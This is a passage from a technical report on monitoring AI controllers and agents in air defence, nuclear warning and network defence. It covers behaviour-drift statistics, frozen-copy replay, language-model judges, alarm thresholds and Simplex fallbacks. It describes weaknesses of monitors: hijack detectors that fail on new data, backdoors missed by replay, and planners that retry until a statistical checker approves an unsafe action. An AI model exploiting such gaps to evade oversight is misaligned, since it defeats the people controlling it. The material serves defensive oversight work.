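Another approach is to give the same situation to two systems that different teams built in different ways, such as a neural network and an older program with fixed rules. The monitor compares their answers and flags a disagreement. This method doesn't require a known right answer, but with only two systems the monitor can't identify which one is wrong. A third system allows a majority vote, but it also has to be built and maintained.

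A monitor that flags disagreements between two systems misses a mistake when both make it, so its benefit depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each system is wrong on 1% of tracks. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of tracks, or 1 in 10,000. If a fifth of each system's errors instead come from a shared cause, such as the same failing radar, both are wrong on about 0.2% of tracks, or 1 in 500.

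A shared language model is an obvious common cause of failure among agents. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two such models can fail together for the same reason, and that testing one system at a time can't reveal this. Two contractors may offer agents that have different names and interfaces but run on the same model. An armed force that wants a real comparison has to ask which model each contractor uses and, ideally, what data it was trained on.

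### Comparing an agent's tool use with its baseline

A monitor can compare an agent with its baseline by counting the agent's actions over a recent period and calculating the share of each type. In the invented example below, a network-defence agent has orders to reduce the number of open alerts.

| Action | Baseline share | Share this week | Average of the two | Contribution to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
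| Read a log | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.018 |
| Query another system | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Close an alert | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.057 |
| Disconnect a machine | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.082 |

The last column shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the distance between two distributions. For each action, let p be the baseline share, q the recent share and m their average. The contribution is

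½ p log₂(p/m) + ½ q log₂(q/m)

The total is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. Here it is 0.082. Most of that comes from the agent closing more alerts, and it is also investigating less.

Whether 0.082 is large depends on how much the agent normally varies. *AgentMark* (2026) reports distances of 0.07 to 0.08 between the first steps of repeated runs of the same agent. Over whole tasks, the distance rose to 0.18 for an agent that used software tools and to 0.46 for another in a simulated household. The network agent's normal variation would need to be measured separately.

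A statistical test can take the number of actions into account. *Agent Drift* (2026) applies the chi-squared test to tool use, as one of twelve measures it combines into a stability index. Suppose the network agent took 200 actions this week, and closed 90 alerts where the baseline predicted 30. For each type of action, the monitor squares the difference between the actual and predicted counts and divides by the predicted count. The results add up to about 143, a total that would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time. The test assumes that actions are independent, but an agent's actions rarely are. A single burst of routine alerts could explain the 60 extra closures, so 143 is weaker evidence of a deviation than it would be if the actions were independent.

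Frequencies also ignore order. An agent that disconnects a machine and then reads its log has the same counts as one that reads the log first. *Agent Drift* therefore includes edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. For quantities such as response time, a monitor can use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every recent measurement with every baseline measurement and counts how often the recent one is larger. If nothing has changed, the recent one should be larger in about half the pairs.

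MI9, a monitoring framework from a team at Barclays bank, combines the Jensen–Shannon and Mann–Whitney methods with rule checking. It keeps a separate baseline for each of the agent's goals, so a legitimate new task doesn't automatically cause an alarm. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report that it detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% for a combination of general-purpose monitoring tools.

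This is weak evidence for a defence monitor. Gemini models wrote the scenarios and the agents' logs, and a Gemini model scored the results. The scenarios came mainly from drug companies, finance, chip manufacturing and law. The 99.81% figure covers the whole framework, so it doesn't show how well the statistical comparison works alone. Wang and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, but they divide false alarms by all detections. The usual rate divides them by the number of harmless cases, and an operator needs that rate to predict the workload. Richard and colleagues cite another monitor, by Shukla, that detected goal drift and three other kinds of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did.

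Some monitors instead learn from labelled examples what a hijacked agent's actions look like, but they can fail badly outside their training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five such detectors on one collection of agent sessions, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. They measured the probability that a detector gives a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector scored 0.999 on new sessions from AgentDrift and 0.52 on AgentDojo. It had learned incidental patterns in its training data, such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones.

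New tools also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that relied on them, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training the detector with some names randomly hidden largely fixed this. An armed force that adds tools to an agent after certification would have to retest the monitor as well as the agent.

### Replaying live inputs through a frozen copy

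The monitor can also use the frozen copy that helps distinguish reprioritisation from goal drift for routine checks. The copy keeps the certified model, settings and starting memory. The monitor prevents the copy from acting and compares its decisions on a sample of live inputs with those of the controller in service.

This test is sensitive for a fixed missile classifier because the same software should give the same answer to the same data, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Even one clear mismatch therefore points to a hardware fault, a changed setting or an altered file.

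The monitor has to compare an agent with its frozen copy statistically, because two runs of the copy will sometimes disagree with each other. Suppose they disagree on 6% of decisions. In a sample of 100 decisions, an unchanged agent would then disagree with the copy about 6 times, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Nine disagreements would be unremarkable, but 15 would be strong evidence of a change. The comparison works best on single decisions, because once the copy chooses a different first step, the recorded inputs for the second step no longer fit what it did.

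Divergence shows that behaviour has changed but not whether the change is warranted, as in the example of the port and the bridge. Engineers can narrow down the cause by loading the agent's current memory into the frozen copy. If the divergence disappears, the memory accounts for it. If it remains, they should check the model and its settings for tampering.

Agreement between the two versions doesn't rule out a backdoor. If an adversary planted one before certification, both versions contain it, and a sample of live inputs probably won't include its trigger.

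### Finding the cause

After an alarm, engineers usually start with the log. Suppose the network agent read a note in its memory that alerts from server 12 are routine, then read a maintenance schedule, and then closed an alert from that server without investigating. Engineers can't tell from the log which item caused the closure, because the log records no run without the note.

A replay system lets engineers make such a run. It records every outside response during the original run, including tool outputs and retrieved documents, and supplies the same responses in the replay. Suppose the agent closes the alert in 18 of 20 unchanged replays, in 17 of 20 without the schedule and in only 4 of 20 without the note. The note is then very probably a cause. If two notes contain the same advice, though, removing only one may make no difference, so the engineers have to remove both.

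Richard and colleagues call this deliberate variation of an agent's memory "state fuzzing", and cite work by Dabas and colleagues that used an agent without memory as a control. They caution that a replay can reproduce only the configuration that was recorded, which doesn't guarantee that the whole deployed system would behave the same way.

Engineers also need the note's provenance, meaning its source, arrival time and path. If the agent wrote the note after a real maintenance period, the alarm probably points to a malfunction. If the note came from a log entry that an outsider could edit, a compromise is more likely. The system has to attach this information when it creates each memory, since engineers often can't reconstruct it later. According to Richard and colleagues, few systems do this.

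### Language models as judges

Many questions about a trajectory, such as whether a step served the user's purpose, are too open-ended to answer with a rule or a count. For these, an auditor can give a language model the assigned task, the recorded steps and written criteria, and ask for a verdict. The model can assess even tools and tasks that have no baseline.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model check at each step whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, it scored 0.93 with both an open Llama model and Claude Sonnet 5.5, where 0.5 is chance. It clearly outperformed the detectors trained on AgentDrift, without any training on AgentDojo itself. On AgentDrift, it scored lower, at 0.86 with Llama and 0.82 with Claude. The Llama version flagged 85% of hijacked sessions there and 22% of harmless ones, some of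 which were deliberately difficult. The Claude version flagged slightly more of the hijacked sessions (87%), but also 31% of the harmless ones.

Part of this performance depended on informative tool names. Hiding the names lowered the Llama version's score on AgentDrift from 0.86 to 0.77. A military system whose tools have code names might cause a similar problem unless the judge also receives a description of each tool.

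Richard and colleagues report more general weaknesses. No judge did well on every type of task in the first set of expert-labelled agent trajectories for testing judges. Verdicts also changed when researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. A judge that reads only the tool calls, as AlignmentCheck did in the test above, avoids that problem but has less information for recognising when an unusual action has a good explanation.

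Judges have come close to human reviewers on some software tasks when they could gather their own evidence, but Richard and colleagues still consider them better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. A cyber command could reasonably use a judge to choose which of a night's thousand trajectories its analysts read first, provided the analysts also read a random sample of those the judge passed.

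## How are false alarms and missed compromises traded off?

The best threshold for a monitor depends on how often compromises occur, what each error costs and how soon the alarm must come.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks an air-defence controller once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. An adversary compromises the controller once in ten years, and the compromise is visible in only one check. The monitor has a 99% chance of detecting it and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 checks of an uncompromised controller.

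This monitor produces about 53 false alarms a year, or 526 over the ten years in which it has one compromise to find. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 1 in 530. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

probability that an alarm is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is 1 in 5,256,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate f has to fall to about 1.9 in 10 million, or one false alarm in ten years. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference.

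Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 1 intrusion record in 50,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected operators to stop caring about alarms well before the rate got that high.

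Axelsson called his base rate subjective, and the one for the battery is invented. No public record shows how often adversaries compromise military controllers, so any real calculation would need a range of base rates.

By the same formula, the chance that a check with no alarm hides a compromise is about 2 in a billion. That figure is low mostly because of the assumed base rate, which puts the chance of a compromise in any given check at only 190 in a billion even without a monitor.

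### The detection curve

Engineers compare thresholds by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As Axelsson explains, both rates are 100% if the monitor flags everything and zero if it flags nothing. A good monitor's curve rises steeply from zero, which means the monitor detects many compromises while the false-alarm rate is still low.

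Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for a sound controller and 3 for a compromised one. A threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of compromises but causes more than 5,000 false alarms a year. Raising it to 3.72 reduces the false alarms to 53 a year, but the detection rate falls to 24%. Detecting 99% of compromises at that false-alarm rate would require compromised controllers to score about 6 on average. The 99% in the first example was therefore optimistic.

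Changing a monitor's threshold only trades false alarms against missed compromises. Reducing one without increasing the other requires a more informative measurement. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* when they monitored a language model solving mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that used a separate model to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors that used the solver's own confidence in its words caught about half.

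### Putting a cost on each error

To choose a point on the curve, somebody has to compare the costs of the two errors. The monitor first calculates a likelihood ratio L for each result:

L = probability of this result if the controller is compromised / probability of this result if it is sound

The odds that the controller is compromised are then L × p/(1 − p). If the monitor stays silent, the expected cost is the probability of a compromise multiplied by the cost of a miss. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is the probability that the controller is sound multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is cheaper when

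L > (cost of false alarm / cost of miss) × (1 − p)/p

If the two errors are equally bad, L has to exceed about 5.3 million to justify an alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 526. At that threshold, the chance that the controller is compromised is only 1 in 10,001. An alarm can therefore be worth raising even when it is almost certainly false, provided that responding to it does little enough harm compared with a miss.

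The rule changes a little if the monitor can wait for more evidence. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, who studied tests that impose a penalty for each further observation. The evidence needed for a verdict rises with the prior odds against it and with the loss if it is wrong, but falls as the penalty grows. In air defence, the penalty is mainly the time another observation takes, so a monitor should accept weaker evidence when a missile is approaching than on a quiet day.

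### Who sets the costs

A battery commander can estimate the harm from working without the controller for an hour, but is poorly placed to judge the harm from missing a compromise. If a compromised controller recommends shooting at an airliner, most of the harm falls on people outside the armed forces. If every battery runs the same software, a miss in one may leave the others exposed. An authority that answers for both kinds of harm should therefore decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Engineers can tell that authority how many false alarms and misses each choice would produce.

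Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten in either direction. The table shows how a difference of that size affects the monitor with bell-shaped scores, still assuming one compromise in ten years.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold for L | False alarms a year | Compromises detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,256 | 3.5 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 526 | 88 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 53 | 1,260 | 57% |

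A disagreement about the base rate has the same effect. An officer who expects a compromise every year rather than every ten years will want a threshold ten times lower, even if everyone agrees on the costs. The staff should therefore record their estimates of the base rate and the costs separately, so that they can update the base rate when new intelligence arrives without reopening the argument about costs.

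If the parties can't agree on one threshold, the monitor could use two. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (Van der Maas and Junges, 2025) classifies a series of observations as unsafe if the risk it implies is above an upper threshold and safe if the risk is below a lower one. Anything in between is inconclusive, and the monitor may give either verdict. Each party could set one threshold, and they could agree to send inconclusive results to an analyst.

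Van der Maas and Junges also define errors differently, measuring them against the risk at the time rather than what actually happened. In their toy example, a car's sensor can't distinguish an icy road from having left the road. The chance that the car has left the road is 10% after a dry reading followed by an icy one, and 59% after a second icy reading. With a limit of 25%, the monitor should raise an alarm at the second icy reading, and they count that alarm as correct even if the car turns out to be on the road. An auditor who compares published error rates has to check which definition each study used.

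### Adding up evidence over time

The calculations so far assume that a compromise appears in only one check, but many compromises would persist. If one lasted a day and the monitor detected it in 99% of checks, the crew would see about 1,400 alarms that day, compared with about one false alarm a week. Two alarms a minute apart would be strong evidence of a compromise, unless a single harmless event could cause both.

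The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, also uses evidence too weak to cause an alarm by itself. After each check, the monitor adds the natural logarithm of L to a running total S. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln L)

The detector raises an alarm when its running score S reaches a threshold h. The reset prevents years of good behaviour from offsetting the evidence of a later compromise.

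Suppose that once a minute the monitor compares the controller's decision with that of a frozen copy. A sound controller disagrees with the copy 6% of the time and a compromised one 20% of the time. Each disagreement adds ln(0.20/0.06), or 1.20, to a running total, and each agreement subtracts 0.16. A disagreement, an agreement and another disagreement take the total from 0 to 1.20, then 1.04, then 2.25. While the controller is sound, agreements are so common that the total keeps returning to zero. After a compromise, the total rises by an average of 0.11 per check. This average is the information per check, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats.

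Two quantities describe the test's performance: the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes two measures of this delay. Lorden's measure assumes that the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the data that make it hardest to detect. Pollak's later measure averages over the earlier data. CUSUM gives the shortest possible delay on Lorden's measure for any required average time between false alarms, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). That result requires the monitor to know how both a sound and a compromised controller behave, but it may not know how a compromised controller behaves when an adversary chooses the behaviour.

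*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives approximations for a high threshold, h. The time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^h, and the delay in detecting a compromise is about h divided by the information per check. If the time between false alarms is exactly e^h checks, with one check a minute, then one false alarm in ten years requires h = ln(5,256,000), or about 15.5. One a week requires about 9.2.

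| Information per check | Delay with one false alarm in ten years | Delay with one false alarm a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 31 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 0.11 nats | 2.3 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 0.01 nats | 26 hours | 15 hours |

Accepting about 520 times as many false alarms shortens the delay before an alarm by only 40%, while doubling the information from each check halves the delay. An armed force that wants faster alarms will therefore usually gain more from better measurements than from a lower alarm threshold.

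If 50 batteries each have one false alarm in ten years, the force has five a year. To reduce that to one in ten years across the whole force, each monitor's threshold h has to rise by ln 50, or about 3.9. That adds about 8 minutes to the detection delay at 0.5 nats per minute and 6.5 hours at 0.01.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor that checks once a minute gets only two or three checks in the 160 seconds that the battery's crew has to decide. If it checks every second, ten years contain about 315 million checks and h rises to 19.6. Detection within 160 seconds then requires at least 0.12 nats a second. This rate is harder to reach because successive radar readings contain many of the same errors, so checking 60 times as often provides less than 60 times the information.

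An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and leaders have only part of that time to decide how to respond. A monitor that needs 31 minutes to detect a compromise would be too late if the controller's behaviour changed only when the attack began. But even a 26-hour delay would be acceptable if the compromise had altered routine behaviour, such as how often the controller dismisses a weak signal, weeks earlier.

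For a network-defence agent, the delay depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that takes 200 actions a week takes about 104,000 in ten years, so h is 11.6. At 0.11 nats per action, the monitor needs about 103 actions, or three and a half days. This could be fast enough to catch an agent that gradually neglects its alerts, but not one that disconnects a headquarters with a single command.

These delays are best cases. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared theory with practice on a civilian problem, detecting when a language model starts to invent facts. Each token (a word or part of a word) carried an estimated 3.5 nats of information, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens, or 56 to 66 tokens when missed cases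 were counted.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements, and recalibrating the score couldn't recover the rest. If a defence monitor fell short of the theory by the same factor of about ten, a theoretical delay of 31 minutes would become more than five hours. Nobody has published the equivalent measurement for a military controller, so that factor is only a reason not to plan with the theoretical delay.

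### Limiting false alarms over a whole mission

A false-alarm rate per check can be misleading because the risk accumulates over repeated checks. The texts in Itkin's study averaged about 120 tokens, so limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% per text required a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per token. The risk also accumulates with CUSUM, over a longer period. Its false alarms may be years apart, but one is almost certain if it runs for long enough.

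Some monitors published in 2026 instead keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm within a set limit, called the false-alarm budget. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) starts with a certificate, a number calculated from the system's state that should fall on average while the system behaves as designed. In the paper's example, the number is a robot's distance from its target. The robot may slip backwards on a slope, so a single increase doesn't prove that something is wrong.

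The monitor tests the certificate by placing imaginary bets against it:

1. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each observation.
2. If the robot slips, the score is +¾. If it moves forward, the score is −¼. With the expected slip rate of one in four, the average score is zero.
3. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies it by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875.
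4. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1 divided by the permitted chance of a false alarm. For a 5% chance, that is 20.

As long as the certificate holds, no betting strategy can increase the monitor's average wealth. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitor runs. The crew can check the result at any time and stop whenever it likes without weakening this guarantee.

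The guarantee holds only if engineers already have a certificate, the monitor can observe the state the certificate depends on, and there is a known limit on how far the number could fall in one step. These conditions suit a robot or an interceptor in flight better than an agent that writes orders. The guarantee doesn't limit misses. In a test that weakened a controller's commands by 5%, each of three versions of the monitor detected the fault in fewer than half of 50 runs. When the commands were 20% weaker, all three detected it in every run, with median delays of about 1,300 to 2,300 observations.

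If a mission has a fixed length, engineers can also choose when the monitor is most sensitive. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a "patience" setting to a similar monitor. In a 400-step mission with a 5% false-alarm budget, the patient version needs a wealth of about 1,090 to raise an alarm at the start, falling to 20 at the end. It ignores brief disturbances after launch but reacts late to an early fault. The impatient version's threshold starts at about 7 and rises to 20. It reacts sooner, but the limit on false alarms over the mission rises from 5% to 13.6%.

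Cao and colleagues tested the impatient version on a simulated robot arm controlled by an AI model. They introduced faults such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm at each alarm reduced this to 19, whereas a monitor with a constant threshold would have left 40. In some of the remaining cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. A battery's crew could face the same problem, because a limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that an alarm comes in time.

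The false-alarm budget covers one mission unless somebody divides it among several. To keep the total risk at 5% over 100 missions, Cao and colleagues' equal split would allow each mission 0.05% and increase the wealth needed to raise an alarm from 20 to 2,000. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two and a half times as much evidence. They also describe halving the budget after each mission, which works for any number of missions but makes the monitor steadily less sensitive. An armed force therefore needs to know whether a supplier's "5%" applies to each check, each mission or the system's whole service life.

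Simpler methods can also limit false alarms over a whole task. Schirmer and colleagues compared betting monitors with a single fixed threshold set from labelled examples. The fixed threshold was competitive and detected failures earlier, although the betting monitors caught more of them in some tests. But to limit false alarms to 0.1% of missions on average, engineers need records of at least 999 missions with a sound controller. The method also assumes that the recorded missions took place under the same conditions as those in service. Peacetime could supply enough records, but the limit might not hold once war changed the inputs.

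### Why the threshold changes in a crisis

War can justify either a more sensitive monitor or a less sensitive one, because it can raise both the rate of compromise and the harm from a false alarm. In peacetime, a crew can usually switch the controller off for an hour with little harm. During a raid, a false alarm removes the controller when the crew most needs it. Suppose war raises the rate of compromise from one in ten years to one a month. If the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the threshold for L falls from 526 to about 4. But if losing the controller becomes so harmful that a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 4,300.

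In a nuclear crisis, a false alarm could contribute to escalation, and a missed compromise could leave leaders relying on a corrupted warning. Both errors could be catastrophic, and their relative harm is very uncertain. A second independent source of evidence, such as another type of sensor, would help more than a more precise estimate of that relative harm.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what it triggers. The invented figures below are again for the monitor with bell-shaped scores and one compromise in ten years.

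| What the alarm triggers | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold for L | False alarms | Compromises detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads the log | 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 29 a day | 83% |
| The crew takes over one battery | 10,000 | 526 | 88 a year | 28% |
| Every battery with the same software switches off its controller | 100 | 52,560 | One in 13 years | 2% |

One monitor can use all three thresholds. A weak signal then prompts an investigation that uses few resources, which may produce enough evidence to justify a more disruptive response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem in civilian networks, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It analyses response policies that include a waiting time. Waiting is reasonable if the harm grows slowly, but not if the next command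 could fire a missile.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that detection can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof concerns financial agents and assumes that no review can intercept the irreversible action, so the conclusion follows largely from the assumption. A battery can avoid that situation if a monitor checks each launch command before releasing it. The check adds delay, and a false alarm may block a shot that the base needs, so the relative harm of false alarms and missed compromises still matters.

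Commanders should agree beforehand on the alarm thresholds for peace, crisis and war, and decide who may switch between them. A crew with 160 seconds can't weigh the loss of an airliner, and if each shift adjusted the threshold itself, auditors couldn't tell which false-alarm rate applied on a given day.

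## What should happen after an alarm?

The harm from the previous section's 88 false alarms a year depends on what follows each one. If the crew takes over and needs an hour to check and restore the controller, the battery is without it for 1% of the year. If every alarm leads to a day of forensic work, the battery is without it for 24% of the year.

### Five responses

| Response | What the controller can still do | Main harm if the alarm is false |
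|---|---|---|
| Alert a human | Everything | Distraction, and less attention to later alarms |
| Reduce its authority | Some actions, such as tracking but not recommending a shot | People have to do the rest |
| Hold its actions | Propose actions that wait for approval | A delay to every action |
| Switch to a fallback | Nothing, though it can keep running for comparison | Weaker performance until control returns |
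| Disconnect it | Nothing | Loss of the controller, and perhaps of the memory that investigators need |

An alert leaves a possibly faulty controller in charge while somebody decides what to do. Reducing the controller's authority is a middle course. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) restrict an agent's actions so that it stays safe even when it misperceives its surroundings. For example, if a track could be either an airliner or a missile, an air-defence battery's controller might still query it or point a second radar at it, since neither action would harm an airliner.

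Holding actions is possible only if there is time to check them. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, gives the condition as

decision time + checking time + enforcement time ≤ time available

When eight missiles arrive together, the battery has 20 seconds for each. If the controller takes 4 seconds to decide and the launcher takes 3 to respond, 13 seconds remain for the automatic check and the crew's approval combined.

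A rejected action also needs a replacement. An earlier safety system for self-driving cars could only bring the car to a full stop, which made it overcautious even when the AI had no fault. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety system instead sends the AI the limits it broke and asks for another proposal. It imposes its own action only if the second proposal also fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is safe as long as the checker never approves an unsafe action.

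A checker that relies on statistics can't meet that condition. If it wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, a controller that keeps trying has a 40% chance of getting one through within ten independent attempts and a 92% chance within fifty, as Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. This can happen without any harmful intent, because language-model planners routinely retry after a rejection. Wan and colleagues propose that the checker list all permitted actions before it sees a proposal, and control the chance that the list contains any unsafe action, so that retrying gains the controller nothing. Allowing only one retry is simpler, and raises the chance of a wrong approval from 5% to just under 10%.

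### Why "off" is not always safe

Stopping a machine after an alarm can be dangerous, although engineers often assume it is safe. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone that loses its obstacle detector and lands at once, possibly in a tree or on a road. They criticise earlier work for assuming that a fallback such as handing over to a human is always safe.

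Disconnecting an air-defence controller after an alarm exchanges one risk for another. A battery that holds its fire won't shoot down an airliner, but it also won't defend an air base under attack. Which risk is present depends on what the tracked object is, and a faulty controller may have misidentified it.

In nuclear warning, human operators already interpret the results, so without AI they would have to sort more raw detections in the same few minutes. They would also lose any AI checks for sensor faults. Leaders might mistake a sudden gap in the warning picture for the start of an attack. Keeping the older software running alongside the AI would be safer, because operators could then stop using the AI's output without losing the warning picture.

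In a network, the intruder keeps working while the agent is off. Analysts would have to take on the alerts it normally closes, about 30 a week in the earlier example. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo its previous actions, such as wrongly disconnecting a headquarters, so the fallback needs a list of recent actions and a way to reverse them.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-developed design for switching to a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others devised in the 1990s for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*:

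- a high-performance controller, which is capable but which nobody has proved safe
- a safe controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge

Engineers verify the safe controller and the switching rule, which can both be small programs. They don't have to prove anything about the neural network, which makes the design attractive for AI. Zheng and colleagues propose this design as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

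The switching rule depends on three regions, which Al-Eryani (2026) defines in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*. The safe set contains every condition in which no harm has occurred. The recoverable set is the part of the safe set from which the fallback can still prevent harm. The trigger set is a smaller region within the recoverable set, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the system is outside it. A common error is to treat the safe and recoverable sets as the same. A car 5 metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour is in the safe set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because it can't brake in time. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft must likewise pull up while the aircraft can still clear the ground.

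The fallback also has to keep working under the conditions that disabled the main controller. Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft that taxied using a neural network trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates failed and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. Their fallback therefore uses only the measurements that remain reliable. Nesti and colleagues also separate the software, running the neural network under Linux and putting the monitor, the safe controller and the connections to sensors and motors in an isolated part of the same chip. The monitor can take over if the network's output is wrong or late.

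Nesti and colleagues tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented failures that the learned controller would have caused. Engineers can write equations for a pendulum and calculate where the safe controller will succeed. An air-defence battery's fallback may be a tired crew with an older program, and nobody can calculate when a crew will succeed. The architecture still applies, but the battery would have to rely on an estimate from exercises instead of a guarantee that the fallback will work.

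### Switching early enough

In the earlier example of a single cruise missile, the battery has 160 seconds to fire. The monitor takes 30 seconds to detect that the controller has gone wrong. The switch to the crew takes 15 seconds, and the crew then needs 70 seconds to build its own picture, identify the missile and fire. These figures are invented.

| Time | Missile's distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
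| 0 s | 60 km | Missile appears on radar |
| 45 s | 48.75 km | Controller begins to treat it as harmless |
| 75 s | 41.25 km | Monitor raises the alarm |
| 90 s | 37.5 km | Crew has control |
| 160 s | 20 km | Crew fires at the last possible moment |

The crew succeeds only if the fault begins within the first 45 seconds (160 − 30 − 15 − 70). If it begins at 60 seconds, the crew is not ready to fire until 175 seconds, when the missile is 16.25 kilometres from the base. When the alarm sounds in that case, the missile is still 37.5 kilometres away and nothing has visibly gone wrong, but it is already too late for the fallback to protect the base.

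Whether the fallback is adequate also depends on the size of the raid. Suppose the crew needs 70 seconds for the first missile and 20 for each further one. If the controller was faulty from the start, and detection and switching took 45 of the 160 seconds available, the crew could deal with three of eight missiles. Even if the crew took over at the start, it could deal with only five, so no switching rule could make this fallback sufficient.

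One way to gain time is to have the monitor check more often, up to a point. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) divides the distance between two vehicles into bands. In the outermost band, the monitor can misjudge the danger in two successive checks before the vehicles are too close. It can misjudge one check in the next band and none in the last. If the checks are too far apart, the vehicle may pass through a whole band between them.

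Another way is to restrict the main controller so that a fallback is always available. Sinha and colleagues' system plans two routes at every step, one for the task and one to a safe place that the vehicle can reach without its neural network. For the battery, part of the crew could maintain its own picture of the raid throughout. If this cut preparation from 70 seconds to 30, the battery could recover from faults that begin as late as 85 seconds, but those people would be unavailable for other work.

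The monitor can also try to predict a violation. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an AI agent's steps so far to estimate how likely the agent is to break a safety rule soon. On 72 recorded test runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation, an average of 3.7 steps beforehand. A monitor that looked for dangerous keywords caught 17 of the 38, because it could react only at the step where the agent called a dangerous tool. The predictive monitor also flagged 4 of the 34 harmless runs. At that rate, a cyber command that switched off its agent at every alarm would interrupt about one harmless task in eight.

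### Needless switches and the return of control

Even a monitor that works perfectly, with no false alarms, will hand over to the fallback too soon if engineers underestimate what the fallback can do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this problem for a wheeled robot by calculating in advance the region where each of several fallbacks works under different conditions. The monitor then looks up the region for the current conditions. In their tests the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so more careful switching rules need not be slow. An air-defence battery could likewise hand over to its crew later for one missile than for three, if exercises had measured how long the crew takes in each case.

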